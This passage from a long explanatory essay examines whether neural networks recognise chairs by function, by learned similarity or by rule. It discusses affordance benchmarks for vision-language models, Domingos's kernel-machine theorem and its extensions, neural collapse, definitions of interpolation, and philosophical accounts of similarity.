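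Whether function or appearance gives the better labels depends partly on what the word "chair" is being used for. A robot looking for somewhere to seat a visitor should reject a chair without a seat, but someone listing the contents of a house would probably call it a "broken chair".

### Why sittable things are not always chairs

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of early AI, argued in the 1970s that a chair can be understood only in relation to human bodies and practices. Chairs suit us because we get tired and because of how our legs bend. If our knees bent backwards like a flamingo's, chairs would be no use for sitting. Chairs also belong with tables and with activities such as eating and writing. Someone who knew only a chair's shape would not know most of what makes it a chair.

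A simulation can include some of this. The figure that Wu and colleagues used has joints with human limits, and that was enough to separate most chairs from other household objects. Practices are harder to include. Ho's four joints explain why people like to lean back, but those joints relax just as well when someone sits on the floor against a wall. Ho suggests that people prefer a raised seat because floors are dirty, chairs are easier to stand up from, and people often sit at tables. But Ho also mentions cultures in which even royalty sat on the floor, and takes the raised seat as given.

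Minsky's box raised a different problem from Dreyfus's, and Stark and Bowyer's trash can raises it again. The trash can passed every test in their definition of a chair but is still a trash can. In 1992 the psychologists Barbara Malt and Eric Johnson tested whether function determines membership in everyday classes of artefact by giving people descriptions of unusual objects. They found that function was neither necessary nor sufficient, since people accepted some objects that lacked the usual function and rejected others that had it but had an unusual physical form.

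The psychologist Paul Bloom proposed in 1996 that whether an object is a chair depends on its maker's intention. On this view, it is a chair if the best explanation of its appearance and possible uses is that someone meant to make the same kind of thing as existing chairs. A chair that has lost its seat still qualifies because someone made it as a chair, but a trash can doesn't, even if it is comfortable to sit on.

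Bloom's account fits these cases better than sittability does, but it gives up much of what made definition by function attractive. A program can measure the height of a seat, but it would have to infer an intention from the object's form, perhaps by comparing it with the forms of other chairs. The account also defines chairs by reference to existing chairs. It isn't an intrinsic description, because someone who had never come across a chair couldn't apply it without first being shown some.

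*Beyond Saying Less* (2026), a paper on vision-language models (networks that take in both pictures and text), includes a definition with the same elements for deciding whether "chair" is a correct label for an image. The image must show a "chair-like seat intended for one person". The definition lists things that count, including stools, bean bags, theatre seats and vehicle seats. Ordinary surfaces do not count "just because a person could sit on them". The rule is workable, but "chair-like" relies on the reader's knowledge of chairs, and the list settles cases that the rest of the definition leaves open.

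### Affordances in recent models

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly examines whether a model can tell what an object is for, not whether knowing this helps it recognise the object's class. The best evidence here that function helps recognition is therefore still the 2019 result for randomly rotated objects. In the newer studies, models often seem to infer an object's function from its name.

*Probing and Bridging Geometry-Interaction Cues for Affordance Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) notes that methods which match images with free text often confuse an object's function with its category. It also reports that networks that capture three-dimensional shape better are also better at marking which parts of an object can be used for an action. This suggests that some of the geometry Stark and Bowyer programmed by hand remains useful.

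*GroundBench* (Sattigeri, 2026) separated the effect of a part's name from that of its geometry in a small test of 19 objects with moving parts, such as doors and buttons. Three OpenAI models had to say which action a part allowed, such as pushing or pulling. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 53%. No model beat that score when the part's position was marked in the image but its name was withheld. When given the name instead, the models scored between 68% and 74%. GPT-5, the strongest of the three, got 17 of the 19 right with the name but no image, compared with 13 when it had both.

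GPT-5 could have done this using the knowledge that people pull doors and push buttons. That is a good way to find out what a named thing is for, but it can't be the basis for recognising the thing, because it starts from the name. However, when GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, was given both the name and the position, removing the images reduced its correct answers from 16 to 9. The three models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may make more use of images.

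Unfamiliar bodies are a harder test, because an object's usual use may no longer apply. Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez (2026), in *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies*, described six robots to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 and asked what each robot could do with the objects in a scene. One robot was a cylinder half a metre high that could lift anything it could get underneath. The models rarely credited a robot with an action it couldn't perform, but they missed many that it could, especially unconventional ones. This is the opposite of the error Stark and Bowyer's program made. A model with this tendency would be more likely to miss that the upturned trash can could serve as a seat than to call it a chair.

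In 2025, Wang and colleagues found a much larger gap between models and people. On 2,000 questions about affordances, the best of 17 models chose exactly the right set of answers 18% of the time, while people did so between 81% and 85% of the time. But the question writers revised their questions until a model failed, which makes the gap larger than it would be on ordinary questions. The 17 models are also well behind those of late 2026.

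A program can also learn affordances directly, from images labelled with uses instead of names. Siva, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *What Objects Enable, Not What They Are*, did this with CLIP, a network that gives images and phrases embeddings in the same space. For an affordance such as "movable", they take the embedding of a phrase for it, p, and the embedding of a phrase for its opposite, q. These two points define a line. If z is the embedding of an image, its position along the line is

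position = (z − q) · (p − q) ÷ |p − q|²

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and |p − q| is the distance between the two phrases. The position is 0 at the opposite, q, and 1 at the affordance, p, so anything above a half counts as movable. Siva and colleagues then used labelled images to adjust the network so that pictures of movable things shifted towards p and pictures of immovable things towards q.

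This method was right 94% of the time for affordances and classes of object that had appeared in training, and 86% of the time for new classes of object. For affordances missing from training, accuracy fell to about 60%. GPT-5.4 at its medium setting, without this training, scored between 79% and 85% across the same tests. In a separate experiment, Siva and colleagues left one affordance out of training and then supplied 16 labelled examples of it, which raised average accuracy from about 70% to over 92%. Labelling by use thus taught the network something about movability that carried over to new classes of object, but it still needed labelled examples to learn a new use.

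## Does a trained network classify by comparing images with its training examples?

A nearest-neighbour classifier keeps its training photographs and compares every new picture with them. A neural network keeps only its weights, but according to step 3 of the argument, its criterion for "chair" is still similarity to the examples. In 2020 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos gave this idea a mathematical form in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*. He proved that when a model is trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, its output equals a sum with one term for each training example. Each term contains a measure of that example's similarity to the new input. Domingos concluded that deep networks, which researchers often credit with discovering new representations of their data, in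 effect memorise the data and use it through a similarity function.

### Kernel machines

A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number saying how similar they are. A kernel machine uses a kernel, K, to calculate a score for a new input x:

score(x) = b + a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the training inputs, b is a constant, and each a is the weight of one example. In a machine that recognises chairs, the examples of chairs would typically have positive weights and the other examples negative ones. Engineers usually choose the kernel, and training determines the weights.

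*xRFM* (2025), a paper on learning from tables of data, gives the Gaussian and Laplace as examples of kernels used in practice. Both shrink towards zero as two inputs move apart. The Laplace kernel has the same form as Nosofsky's formula for how similarity falls with distance, so a kernel machine that uses it closely resembles the exemplar model of human categorisation.

Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, set out the strict definition. The kernel must give the same value whichever input comes first, and it must be positive semi-definite. In practice this second condition means that the kernel is a dot product of features:

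K(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′)

The function φ turns an input into a list of features, and the dot means the same as in the formula for affordances. The weights a and the constant b must not depend on the new input.

When the kernel is written as a dot product, the sum over examples becomes b + v · φ(x), where v is the single list a₁φ(x₁) + … + aₙφ(xₙ). An engineer who has calculated v can delete the training examples without changing any score. The same machine can therefore be described either as comparing inputs with examples or as applying fixed weights to features. With some kernels, including the Gaussian, the list of features is infinitely long, so the engineer can't write v out and has to keep the examples.

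### Deriving the theorem

Let f(x) be the "chair" score that a network gives to a photograph x, and let L be the total loss on the training examples. Domingos assumes that the training steps are infinitely small, so that each weight changes smoothly over time:

dwⱼ/dt = −∂L/∂wⱼ

This equation, called gradient flow, means that each weight moves at a speed equal to the slope of the loss, in the downhill direction.

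Now take a photograph x that is not among the training examples. Its score changes during training only because the weights change. The chain rule of calculus adds up the effects of all the weights:

df(x)/dt = Σⱼ ∂f(x)/∂wⱼ × dwⱼ/dt

The loss depends on the weights only through the network's scores on the training examples, so the chain rule also applies to the loss:

∂L/∂wⱼ = Σᵢ eᵢ × ∂f(xᵢ)/∂wⱼ

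Here eᵢ is the error signal of example i, the rate at which the loss rises with the score on that example. When the loss is half the squared error, eᵢ is the score minus the target, so it is negative for a chair whose score is still too low.

Gradient flow allows −∂L/∂wⱼ to replace dwⱼ/dt in the equation for df(x)/dt. Writing out ∂L/∂wⱼ as the sum over examples and collecting the terms that belong to each example then gives

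df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ eᵢ × K(x, xᵢ), where K(x, xᵢ) = Σⱼ ∂f(x)/∂wⱼ × ∂f(xᵢ)/∂wⱼ

This K is the tangent kernel. The gradient of the score at x lists, for each weight, how much the score on x would change if that weight increased slightly. The tangent kernel is the dot product of the gradients at two inputs, so it is large when the same changes to the weights would raise both scores.

Suppose a training step raises the "chair" score of a labelled photograph of a kitchen chair. The same step also raises the score of an office chair photograph that has a high kernel value with the first one, even though the network has never been trained on it. A photograph of a dog keeps the same score if its kernel value with the kitchen chair photograph is zero.

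Adding up the changes over the whole of training gives the theorem:

final score(x) = initial score(x) − Σᵢ ∫ eᵢ K(x, xᵢ) dt

In the loss-weighted form of the theorem, the trained network's score for x is the untrained network's score plus a contribution from every training example. At each moment of training, an example adds to its contribution its current error signal multiplied by its current similarity to x.

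Domingos also rearranged the formula to look more like a kernel machine. The final score becomes the initial score plus the sum, over all training examples, of each example's weight times its path kernel. The path kernel is the tangent kernel alone, added up over the course of training, and the weight is an average of the example's error signal with the sign reversed.

### The same function as a rule

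A model with two features and two training examples is small enough to work out by hand. The chair is (1, 0), with a target score of 1, and the non-chair is (0, 1), with a target of −1. The model's score is w · x, which is w₁ times the first feature plus w₂ times the second. Both weights start at zero, and the loss is half the squared error.

Raising w₁ or w₂ by a small amount changes the score by that amount times the corresponding feature. The gradient of the score with respect to the weights is therefore the input x itself, and the tangent kernel of two inputs is their dot product, which doesn't change during training. The kernel is zero between the two training examples, so training on one has no effect on the score of the other.

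The chair's score starts at 0, which is 1 too low. As training continues, the score is 1 − e⁻ᵗ and the error signal is −e⁻ᵗ, so the error fades away. Added up over all of training, the chair's error signal comes to −1. The non-chair's comes to +1. The loss-weighted form then gives

score(x) = x · (1, 0) − x · (0, 1)

An input of (0.9, 0.2) has a similarity of 0.9 to the chair and 0.2 to the non-chair. Its score is 0.7, so the model classifies it as a chair. This looks like a comparison with two remembered examples.

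But x · (1, 0) is the first feature of x, and x · (0, 1) is the second, so the model has also learned the rule "first feature minus second", which it stores as the weights (1, −1). That rule applies to every possible input, including (50, 20), which is far from both examples and scores 30. The formula containing the two examples is the same whether or not the rule is correct, but the model is right everywhere only if chairs really are the things whose first feature is larger than their second. Otherwise it makes mistakes, perhaps even close to its examples.

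Domingos's theorem covers every suitably smooth model trained by gradient descent, including any that has found exactly the right rule, so the theorem alone doesn't show that a network lacks a rule.

Different examples could also have produced the same model. Training on the single input (1, −1) with a target of 2 gives the same weights, (1, −1). In this small case, the sum over examples describes how the model came about, but the examples can't be recovered from the finished model. More complicated kernels can preserve more of the data. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) describes an attack that recovers a kernel machine's training examples by querying it.

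The two-feature model also shows that a tangent kernel measures similarity only in a loose sense. The kernel value between (10, 0) and the chair is 10, but the chair's kernel value with itself is only 1. Unlike the Laplace kernel, a tangent kernel has no upper limit and needn't fall with distance. People who hear that a network compares new pictures with old ones probably imagine something more like the Laplace kernel.

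### Weights that depend on the new input

The rearranged formula also falls short of the strict definition of a kernel machine, because an example's weight varies with the new input. The weight is an average of the example's error signal over training, and moments when the tangent kernel between the example and the new input was large count for more. Suppose the network got the kitchen chair badly wrong early in training and almost right later. The kitchen chair will then have a large weight for a new photograph that resembled it mostly early in training, and a small weight for one that resembled it only late in training. The term b is not constant either, because it is the untrained network's score, which can differ from one photograph to the next.

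Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find these shifting weights hard to interpret and prefer the loss-weighted form. In their view, the theorem establishes that the change in the network's output at each moment has the form of a kernel machine. The finished network is the total of those changes. The new input affects the weights only through its kernel values, so the formula still involves only the untrained network, the error signals and the similarities.

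The similarities come from both the examples and the network's design, because they are built from gradients, which depend on how people arranged its layers. Domingos accepts in the lecture slides *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines* that the architecture incorporates knowledge. For example, a network that applies the same small filter all over an image may treat two pictures of a chair in different positions as similar before it has processed any labelled chairs.

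### From infinitely small steps to real training

Real training uses steps of finite size. Courtois and colleagues put typical step sizes between 0.00001 and 0.1, and they derived a version of the theorem for such steps. It has the same sum over examples plus an error term, which is at most of the order of the sum of the squared step sizes. Taking twice as many steps of half the size therefore halves this bound. For linear models such as the two-feature one, the error is zero.

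Real training also uses a random batch of examples at each step, and often an optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight and carries over part of the previous steps. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the theorem to these methods. The extended formula gives the network's output averaged over the random choice of batches, again with an error that shrinks with the step size, though more slowly for Adam. *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) derives the next correction, which depends on how sharply the loss curves. For ordinary gradient descent, this correction is itself a sum over training examples. Random batches add another term that depends on the noise they introduce.

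These results assume smooth networks. Many real networks replace negative numbers with zero, an operation whose slope jumps at zero. The proofs of Guo and colleagues cover such networks only as long as training doesn't push a neuron's input across that point. With that caveat, the sum over examples is a good approximation for realistic training with small steps.

Bell and colleagues removed the approximation for finite training steps. Each step moves the weights in a straight line from their old values to their new ones. The program calculates the gradients of the training examples once, at the start of the line, but the gradient for a new photograph changes along it. Courtois and colleagues used the gradient at the start for both, which caused their error. Bell and colleagues averaged the new photograph's gradient over the line and took the dot product of that average with the training gradients.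 This gives the exact change in the output, so the finished network is exactly a sum of kernel machines, one for each training step.

To merge them into a single kernel machine, Bell and colleagues needed error signals that stay the same throughout training, so they treated the logarithms of the class probabilities as the network's output. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so raising that logarithm by 0.1 always lowers the loss by 0.1. Every example then has an error signal of −1 for its correct class and zero for the others. They also set the last layer's weights to zero before training, so the untrained network gives the same output for every picture and b is a constant.

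With this choice, all the examples carry the same weight, and nearly everything the network has learned ends up in the kernel. To count as a kernel, the function also needs an artificial tag on each input, "training" or "new", that determines how the gradient is calculated. Without the tags, the order of the two inputs would matter. The equivalence is exact, but the similarity measure is complicated and built from the whole training run, and nobody would have chosen it in advance.

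Bell and colleagues tested the formula on a small network that sorted points into three clusters, and it reproduced the network's outputs to within the computer's rounding error. They also tested it on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. With a single gradient for each step, as in the older formula, the result matched the network poorly. A close match required 200 gradients along each step, which suggests that the older formula's approximation can be inaccurate even for a simple image classifier.

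Bell and colleagues then looked at which examples contributed to the network's outputs in the three-cluster problem. The kernel values did not follow the distance between the points. Some examples near the boundary between classes counted slightly more than others, probably because the network had kept misclassifying them until late in training. In most directions, the kernel values became higher and more stable as new points moved away from the training data. A similarity that fades with distance, as in Nosofsky's formula, would at least let a model reject such points. A network with a kernel like this one would classify inputs unlike its training data confidently, whether or not it was right.

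### Networks that find a rule and networks that don't

Domingos thought the theorem explained why networks are brittle. In high-dimensional spaces, kernel methods tend to get worse the further a new input is from the nearest example, so networks should too. This is how the argument gets from step 3 to step 4.

Courtois and colleagues tested this with a task whose rule they knew. They trained a network to fill in the inside of a shape, given its outline. A program can do this by moving along each row of pixels and counting how many times it has crossed the outline. If the count is odd, the pixel is inside. This works for clean outlines that a row crosses one pixel at a time. A network with enough layers and the right weights could carry out this procedure.

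Courtois and colleagues trained a U-Net, a type of network that turns one image into another, on 10,000 shapes. They scored it by dividing the area shared by its answer and the correct answer by the area the two covered together. Its final score was 99.8%. The network also filled in some tricky new shapes perfectly, including one that the researchers thought might confuse a person, but it scored only 51% on a still more intricate shape. They concluded that it had not learned the rule, and they took this as support for Domingos.

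The failure shows that the network wasn't counting crossings correctly, but not that it was comparing the shape with known ones. A different rule that works only for fairly simple outlines would fail in the same way. Courtois and colleagues couldn't check directly whether the network was making such comparisons, because calculating its tangent kernel was too much work. They had also trained it with an optimiser that their version of the theorem doesn't cover.

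Courtois and colleagues next reduced the problem to a single row of 128 pixels and designed a network whose structure matched the counting rule. The narrowest versions had enough weights to express the rule, but they learned it only when their starting weights were already very close to the solution. Versions with a width of eight or more learned it without that head start. One of these was trained on 10,000 rows with ten marked pixels each, out of roughly 100 trillion possible rows, and then tested on 100,000 rows with twenty marked pixels each. The error was about one in ten million, and the researchers accept that this network had learned the correct procedure.

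Training did worse after small changes to the network's design. With a larger filter in one layer, it no longer found the rule at any width. With extra layers, it found an approximate solution whose error was about 0.001 on rows with ten marked pixels, like those in the training set. The error rose to about 0.01 on rows with twenty, as expected if networks get worse away from their examples, but fell to about 0.0001 on rows with four, which were also unlike the training data. For this network, the difficulty of the row seems to have mattered more than its distance from the examples.

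Courtois and colleagues take the whole series as evidence that a network learns only by similarity and that nothing guarantees it will extrapolate. The second conclusion is fair. But the networks that found the rule also learned from examples by gradient descent. Any version of the theorem that applies to the failures also applies to the successes, so it can't explain the difference between them. The network's design and starting weights explain more of it.

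In a last experiment, the kernel was simple enough to calculate. Each row had 64 pixels, two of them marked, and the network had to decide whether the middle of the row lay between the two marks. Comparing pixels doesn't solve this task, because two rows can be equally far from a third but have different labels. After training on 1,024 rows, the network classified all 2,016 possible rows correctly. The theorem applied to this training run, apart from the error due to finite steps, so a network that followed the rule perfectly was also approximately a sum over its training examples. The test was fairly easy, though, since the training set was about half the size of the full set.

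### A starting point that training never corrects

Guo and colleagues' first paper gives a small example of how a network can fail outside its training data. They trained a network with six neurons to reproduce the line y = 2x + 1 from inputs between 0 and 1.98. Each neuron outputs zero until x passes a threshold. In one version, all the thresholds started at 1. In the other, one neuron's threshold started at 2, just outside the training range.

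That neuron was inactive on every training example, so changing its weights would not have changed the loss, and training did not change them. When x is 3, the neuron becomes active and adds its untrained output to the prediction. In the theorem, this part of the prediction comes from the initial score, and no training example helps correct it. Test error stayed higher than in the version whose thresholds all lay inside the range.

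Both versions had the same training examples, and the test inputs were equally far from them. The versions differed in whether the examples had exercised every part of the network that the test inputs would use. This condition is more specific than closeness to the examples, and researchers can check it. Guo and colleagues collect the gradients of the training inputs, count how many independent directions they cover, and check whether the test inputs add any more. They also report that a network trained on handwritten digits was generally more accurate on printed digits with higher kernel similarity to the training data.

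### Does training discover a representation?

Domingos compared the kernel's role in networks with its role in kernel machines, where an engineer usually sets the kernel before training. Whether that comparison is fair depends on how much a network's kernel changes during training.

The tangent kernel barely changes during training in extremely wide networks. *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, a forum essay, explains why. The output is a sum over a huge number of neurons, so each neuron needs to change only slightly for the total to change a lot. In the limit of infinite width, the individual neurons don't change at all, so the network is a kernel machine whose kernel stays at its initial value and doesn't depend on the training data. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) studies when this simplification holds for classifiers and gives an explicit formula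 for the trained network in terms of its starting outputs, the kernel and the training targets.

Practical networks are narrower, and Guo and colleagues note that the best ones consistently outperform fixed kernels of this sort. They also tracked how the kernel changes as a network learns to separate points on a circle from points inside it. For several chosen points, they found the 100 nearest training points. These neighbours were a mixture of both classes when measured by ordinary distance, but when measured by the kernel they became increasingly uniform during training, until most had the same label as the chosen point. Small photographs of animals and vehicles showed the same pattern. Before training, the kernel gave high similarity to images across all the classes, but afterwards it did so mainly for images with the same label.

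This makes step 3 less informative than it first appears. A network may classify a picture as a chair because the picture has high kernel values with labelled chairs, but those values are high partly because training led the network to treat chairs alike. The explanation leaves out how the network came to treat a throne and an office chair as similar, which is what people usually mean when they say a network has a representation.

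*Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) analyses very wide networks set up so that their neurons learn features. The trained network is still a kernel predictor, but its kernel has adapted to the data. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) uses a kernel that changes with the weights throughout training to bound the error on new data. So a network can have the form of a kernel machine and also discover a representation, and Domingos was wrong to treat the kernel form as evidence against that discovery.

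### Comparing with class averages

The theorem describes a network by its training history. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) found a much simpler pattern in the embeddings of the second-to-last layer. They kept training networks that already classified all, or almost all, of their training images correctly. The loss can still fall at that stage because the networks give the correct labels probabilities below 1.

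During this extra training, the embeddings of all the images in a class moved closer together until they almost coincided with the class average. The class averages spread out until they were equally far from one another and from their common centre. With three classes they form an equilateral triangle, and with four a regular tetrahedron. Each class's row of weights in the final layer came to point in the same direction as the line from that centre to the class's average. Papyan and colleagues called this neural collapse, and they observed it in three types of network on seven standard image datasets with equal numbers of images in each class.

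A network in this state picks the class whose average is nearest. To see why, let h be the embedding of a new picture and m the average of a class, both measured from the centre. The squared distance between them is

|h − m|² = |h|² − 2(h · m) + |m|²

The term |h|² is the same for every class because it depends only on the picture, and |m|² is the same because all the averages are equally far from the centre. The nearest average is therefore the one with the largest h · m. That class also gets the highest score, because the final layer's weights point along the averages.

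Suppose the averages are (1, 0) for "chair", (−0.5, 0.87) for "table" and (−0.5, −0.87) for "dog", and a new picture has the embedding (0.6, 0.3). Its dot products with the three averages are 0.6, −0.04 and −0.56, and its distances from them are 0.5, 1.24 and 1.61. Both methods classify the picture as "chair".

A class average is a prototype, so late in training the final layer works more like a prototype model than an exemplar model. If the members of a class lie close to their average, replacing them with that average loses very little information. This may partly explain why prototype models did as well as exemplar models when Battleday and colleagues used embeddings to predict how people sort photographs.

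Neural collapse concerns the embeddings of training images. It does not guarantee that the embedding of an upside-down chair will be near the "chair" average, and the network will choose the nearest class even if the embedding is far from every average. Recognising a chair depends mostly on the earlier layers, which have to map thrones and kitchen chairs to almost the same point. Saying that the final layer compares embeddings with averages does not explain how the earlier layers do this, and neither does the kernel.

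So three descriptions of a fully trained network may all be accurate. It is approximately a sum over its training examples, its final layer compares embeddings with class averages, and its weights define a rule that applies to any grid of pixels. Step 3 is true under the first description, but only if "similarity" can mean whatever training has made it mean, and in that sense step 3 is too weak to support step 4. A defender of the argument would have to add that unfamiliar chairs have low or misleading similarities to the familiar ones, which is a claim about particular networks that we can't prove or disprove with mathematics alone.

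### What counts as interpolation

People often express step 4 by saying that networks can interpolate but not extrapolate. The difference is clear for a single measurement, such as seat height. If a network was trained on chairs with seats between 40 and 50 centimetres high, classifying a chair with a seat at 45 centimetres requires interpolation, and classifying one with a seat at 70 requires extrapolation.

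With many measurements, interpolation usually means falling inside the convex hull of the training examples, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For three points on a sheet of paper, the convex hull is the triangle with those points as corners. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) used this definition in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* and found that new images almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training set. This makes sense because a weighted average of photographs is a blurred overlay, and a new picture of a chair is hardly ever an exact overlay of old pictures.

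As the number of measurements grows, a new case becomes less likely to fall inside the hull. To be inside, it must at least lie between the smallest and largest training values on every measurement. With 1,000 training examples, the chance of this is 999 in 1,001 for one measurement, but only about 1 in 22,000 for 5,000 independent measurements. Pixels are not independent, so the numbers differ for images, but Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real images and in the embeddings of trained networks.

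Networks nevertheless classify most new images from familiar collections correctly. By this definition they are almost always extrapolating when they do so, and Balestriero and colleagues therefore concluded that whether an image lies inside the hull is a poor guide to whether a network will classify it correctly. In the two-feature model, for example, the convex hull of the examples is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), lies inside the hull but scores 0, which favours neither class. The input (0.9, 0.2) lies just outside and gets a clear score of 0.7.

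Guo and colleagues use "interpolation" differently, to mean any prediction that combines the training examples through a kernel. In that sense, the two-feature model interpolates even at (50, 20), and every model covered by the theorem always interpolates. Statisticians also say that a model interpolates if it fits every training example exactly, regardless of where new inputs lie.

The claim that networks only interpolate is therefore false on the convex-hull definition and true by construction on the kernel definition. Neither definition helps predict whether a network will recognise a chair hanging from a ceiling. That would require measuring how far the embedding of such a picture lies from those of ordinary chairs, or simply testing the network on such pictures.

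## What makes two images similar to a network?

A photograph of a gilded throne resembles a photograph of a kitchen chair because both show a seat, and a photograph of a chandelier because both are mostly gold. If a network recognises chairs by their similarity to labelled examples, how it classifies the throne depends on which resemblance counts for more. We therefore can't use step 3 to predict the classification until we specify how to measure similarity.

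In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that calling two things similar conveys very little unless one adds in what respect. Any two things are alike in countless ways. A chair and a dog, for example, both have four legs and weigh less than a bus. Goodman's own example was luggage at an airport, which an onlooker may compare by shape and colour, a pilot by weight, and passengers by owner and destination.

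### Why counting shared properties doesn't help

Counting all the properties that two things share does not remove the need to choose a respect in which to compare them. The physicist Satosi Watanabe showed why in *Knowing and Guessing* (1969).

Suppose we describe objects by two facts, whether they have legs and whether they have a back. There are four kinds of object. A kitchen chair has both, a stool has only legs, a car seat has only a back, and a ball has neither. We can build further predicates from these facts with "and", "or" and "not", such as "has legs or a back". If we treat predicates that are true of the same kinds as the same predicate, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible predicates, because a predicate can be either true or false of each of the four kinds.

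A predicate that the kitchen chair and the stool share must include both of them, but it can include or exclude the car seat and the ball. That leaves 2 × 2 = 4 predicates:

- has legs
- has legs or a back
- has legs or lacks a back
- has a back or lacks one

The same reasoning gives four for the kitchen chair and the ball:

- has both legs and a back, or neither
- has legs or lacks a back
- has a back or lacks legs
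- has a back or lacks one

If there are n kinds, there are 2ⁿ predicates, and any two kinds share 2ⁿ⁻² of them. This is called the ugly duckling theorem because it implies that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two distinguishable swans are to each other.

Which objects count as similar depends on which facts are treated as basic. If these are "has legs" and "has a back", the kitchen chair agrees with the stool and the car seat on one fact each and with the ball on none. "Has both or neither" looks contrived, but another language could have a basic word for it, "matched", alongside a word for "has legs". Its speakers could define "has a back" as "has legs and is matched, or has no legs and is unmatched". On their two basic words, the kitchen chair agrees with the ball once and with the car seat not at all. A learner who started from that language would extend the same example to different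 things, and logic alone gives no reason to prefer our vocabulary to theirs.

In *Natural Kinds* (1969), W. V. Quine had already suggested where a preference might come from. A child who learns "yellow" from a few samples must find some colours closer to the samples than others, or the samples would not help the child classify a new colour. Quine concluded that learners are born with a sense of likeness, which experience and science later revise. This inborn sense leads to fairly good predictions because animals whose sense of likeness led to bad ones tended to die before reproducing.

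### Where a network's measure comes from

An untrained network also starts with a built-in measure of similarity, though engineers rather than evolution supplied it. Even with random weights, it gives every picture an embedding, and some embeddings are closer together than others. The architecture makes these embeddings less sensitive to some differences between pictures than to others. Training then changes both the measure and the tangent kernel.

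The training objective determines which pictures a network has to treat alike. With labelled examples, these are the pictures that share a label, so it matters how specific the labels are. Many of the networks discussed below learned from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Mueller (2020), in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, points out that the classes include more than 100 types of dog but no class for dogs in general. ImageNet also has classes for thrones, folding chairs and rocking chairs but none for chairs in general, so training rewards a network for telling them apart.

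Engineers also alter training pictures at random while keeping their labels. If a program mirrors half the photographs of chairs, the network learns that left and right don't matter. Mirroring would be a mistake for handwritten letters, because it would teach the network to confuse "b" with "d". Engineers therefore choose alterations according to which differences they judge irrelevant. Mueller suspects that when a network's categories resemble human ones, the cause is as likely to be training sets designed by people as the algorithm.

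### How layers cancel out position, lighting and pose

Buckner uses the term "transformational abstraction" for the way a network's layers change which images count as similar. A cat seen from the front may share more pixel values with a dog seen from the front than with a cat seen from behind. Position, size, angle and lighting cause such mismatches for almost every class, and computer vision researchers call them nuisance variables. The layers have to represent the two cats as more similar to each other than to the dog.

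Buckner's account concerns convolutional neural networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. A simple filter subtracts each pixel's brightness from that of the pixel to its right. On a row of four pixels with values 100, 100, 180 and 180, it gives 0, 80 and 0, which marks an edge in the middle. If brighter light adds 20 to every pixel, the output is still 0, 80 and 0. The next step, max-pooling, keeps only the largest output from a small neighbourhood, here 80. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, the row becomes 100, 180, 180 and 180, and the filter gives 80, 0 and 0. Max-pooling again gives 80, so the later layers receive the same number from all three rows.

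Halving the light would halve the output to 40, so later layers must still compensate for brightness. Changes in pose are harder to handle. A network can learn separate filters for edges at different angles and pool their outputs, so that it detects an edge at any of those angles. Further layers combine edges into corners, and corners into larger parts. By repeating the filtering and pooling, the network can learn from labelled photographs which changes to tolerate. At the time of Buckner's paper, such networks found between 50% and 70% of the chairs in a standard set of cluttered photographs, where "chair" was the hardest of the 20 classes.

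Buckner defines abstraction relative to a classification task. One way of representing pictures is more abstract than another if it tolerates more of the variation that is irrelevant to the task. The network can still retain information about that variation. Buckner cites a 2016 study in which the deepest layers contained the most accessible information about nuisance variables, such as an object's position. A chair's orientation may therefore have little effect on its "chair" score and still be recoverable from its embedding.

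Many newer networks are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with all the others. They don't need max-pooling, but Buckner's definition still applies to them. A network's measure of similarity also differs from layer to layer. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* compared layers with people's behaviour and found that the last layer matched best in every convolutional network tested. In transformers trained on images paired with text, the best match was in the middle.

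### The regress objection

Around 1900, Edmund Husserl objected to theories that build general ideas out of similarities, and his objection also applies to Buckner's account. A red triangle resembles both a red square and a green triangle. Anyone who derives "red" from the first resemblance and "triangle" from the second must explain how the two resemblances differ. One answer is that the first is like other resemblances among red things, but this groups resemblances by a further resemblance, which raises the same question again. Another is that the first is a resemblance in colour, which relies on the idea of colour that the theory was supposed to explain.

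A network can avoid the regress when it sorts pictures, because it can respond to the respect in which they are alike without identifying it. A filter that subtracts a pixel's green value from its red value responds strongly to red surfaces without comparing them with other red things. For "chair", the labels determine which of these responses the network should use. The people who wrote the labels already had the category, so this doesn't explain how anyone first acquired it. Husserl also thought that a cluster of similar things could never amount to a concept that someone can reason with. He may be right, but a program can label photographs correctly without such a concept.

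### Texture and shape

A cat with the skin of an elephant still looks like a cat to most people. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether convolutional networks (CNNs) would also classify such pictures by shape. They used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another to combine the shape of one object with the texture of something else. This gave them 1,280 pictures across 16 classes, including chairs. People saw a picture for 300 milliseconds and then clicked an icon to choose a class.

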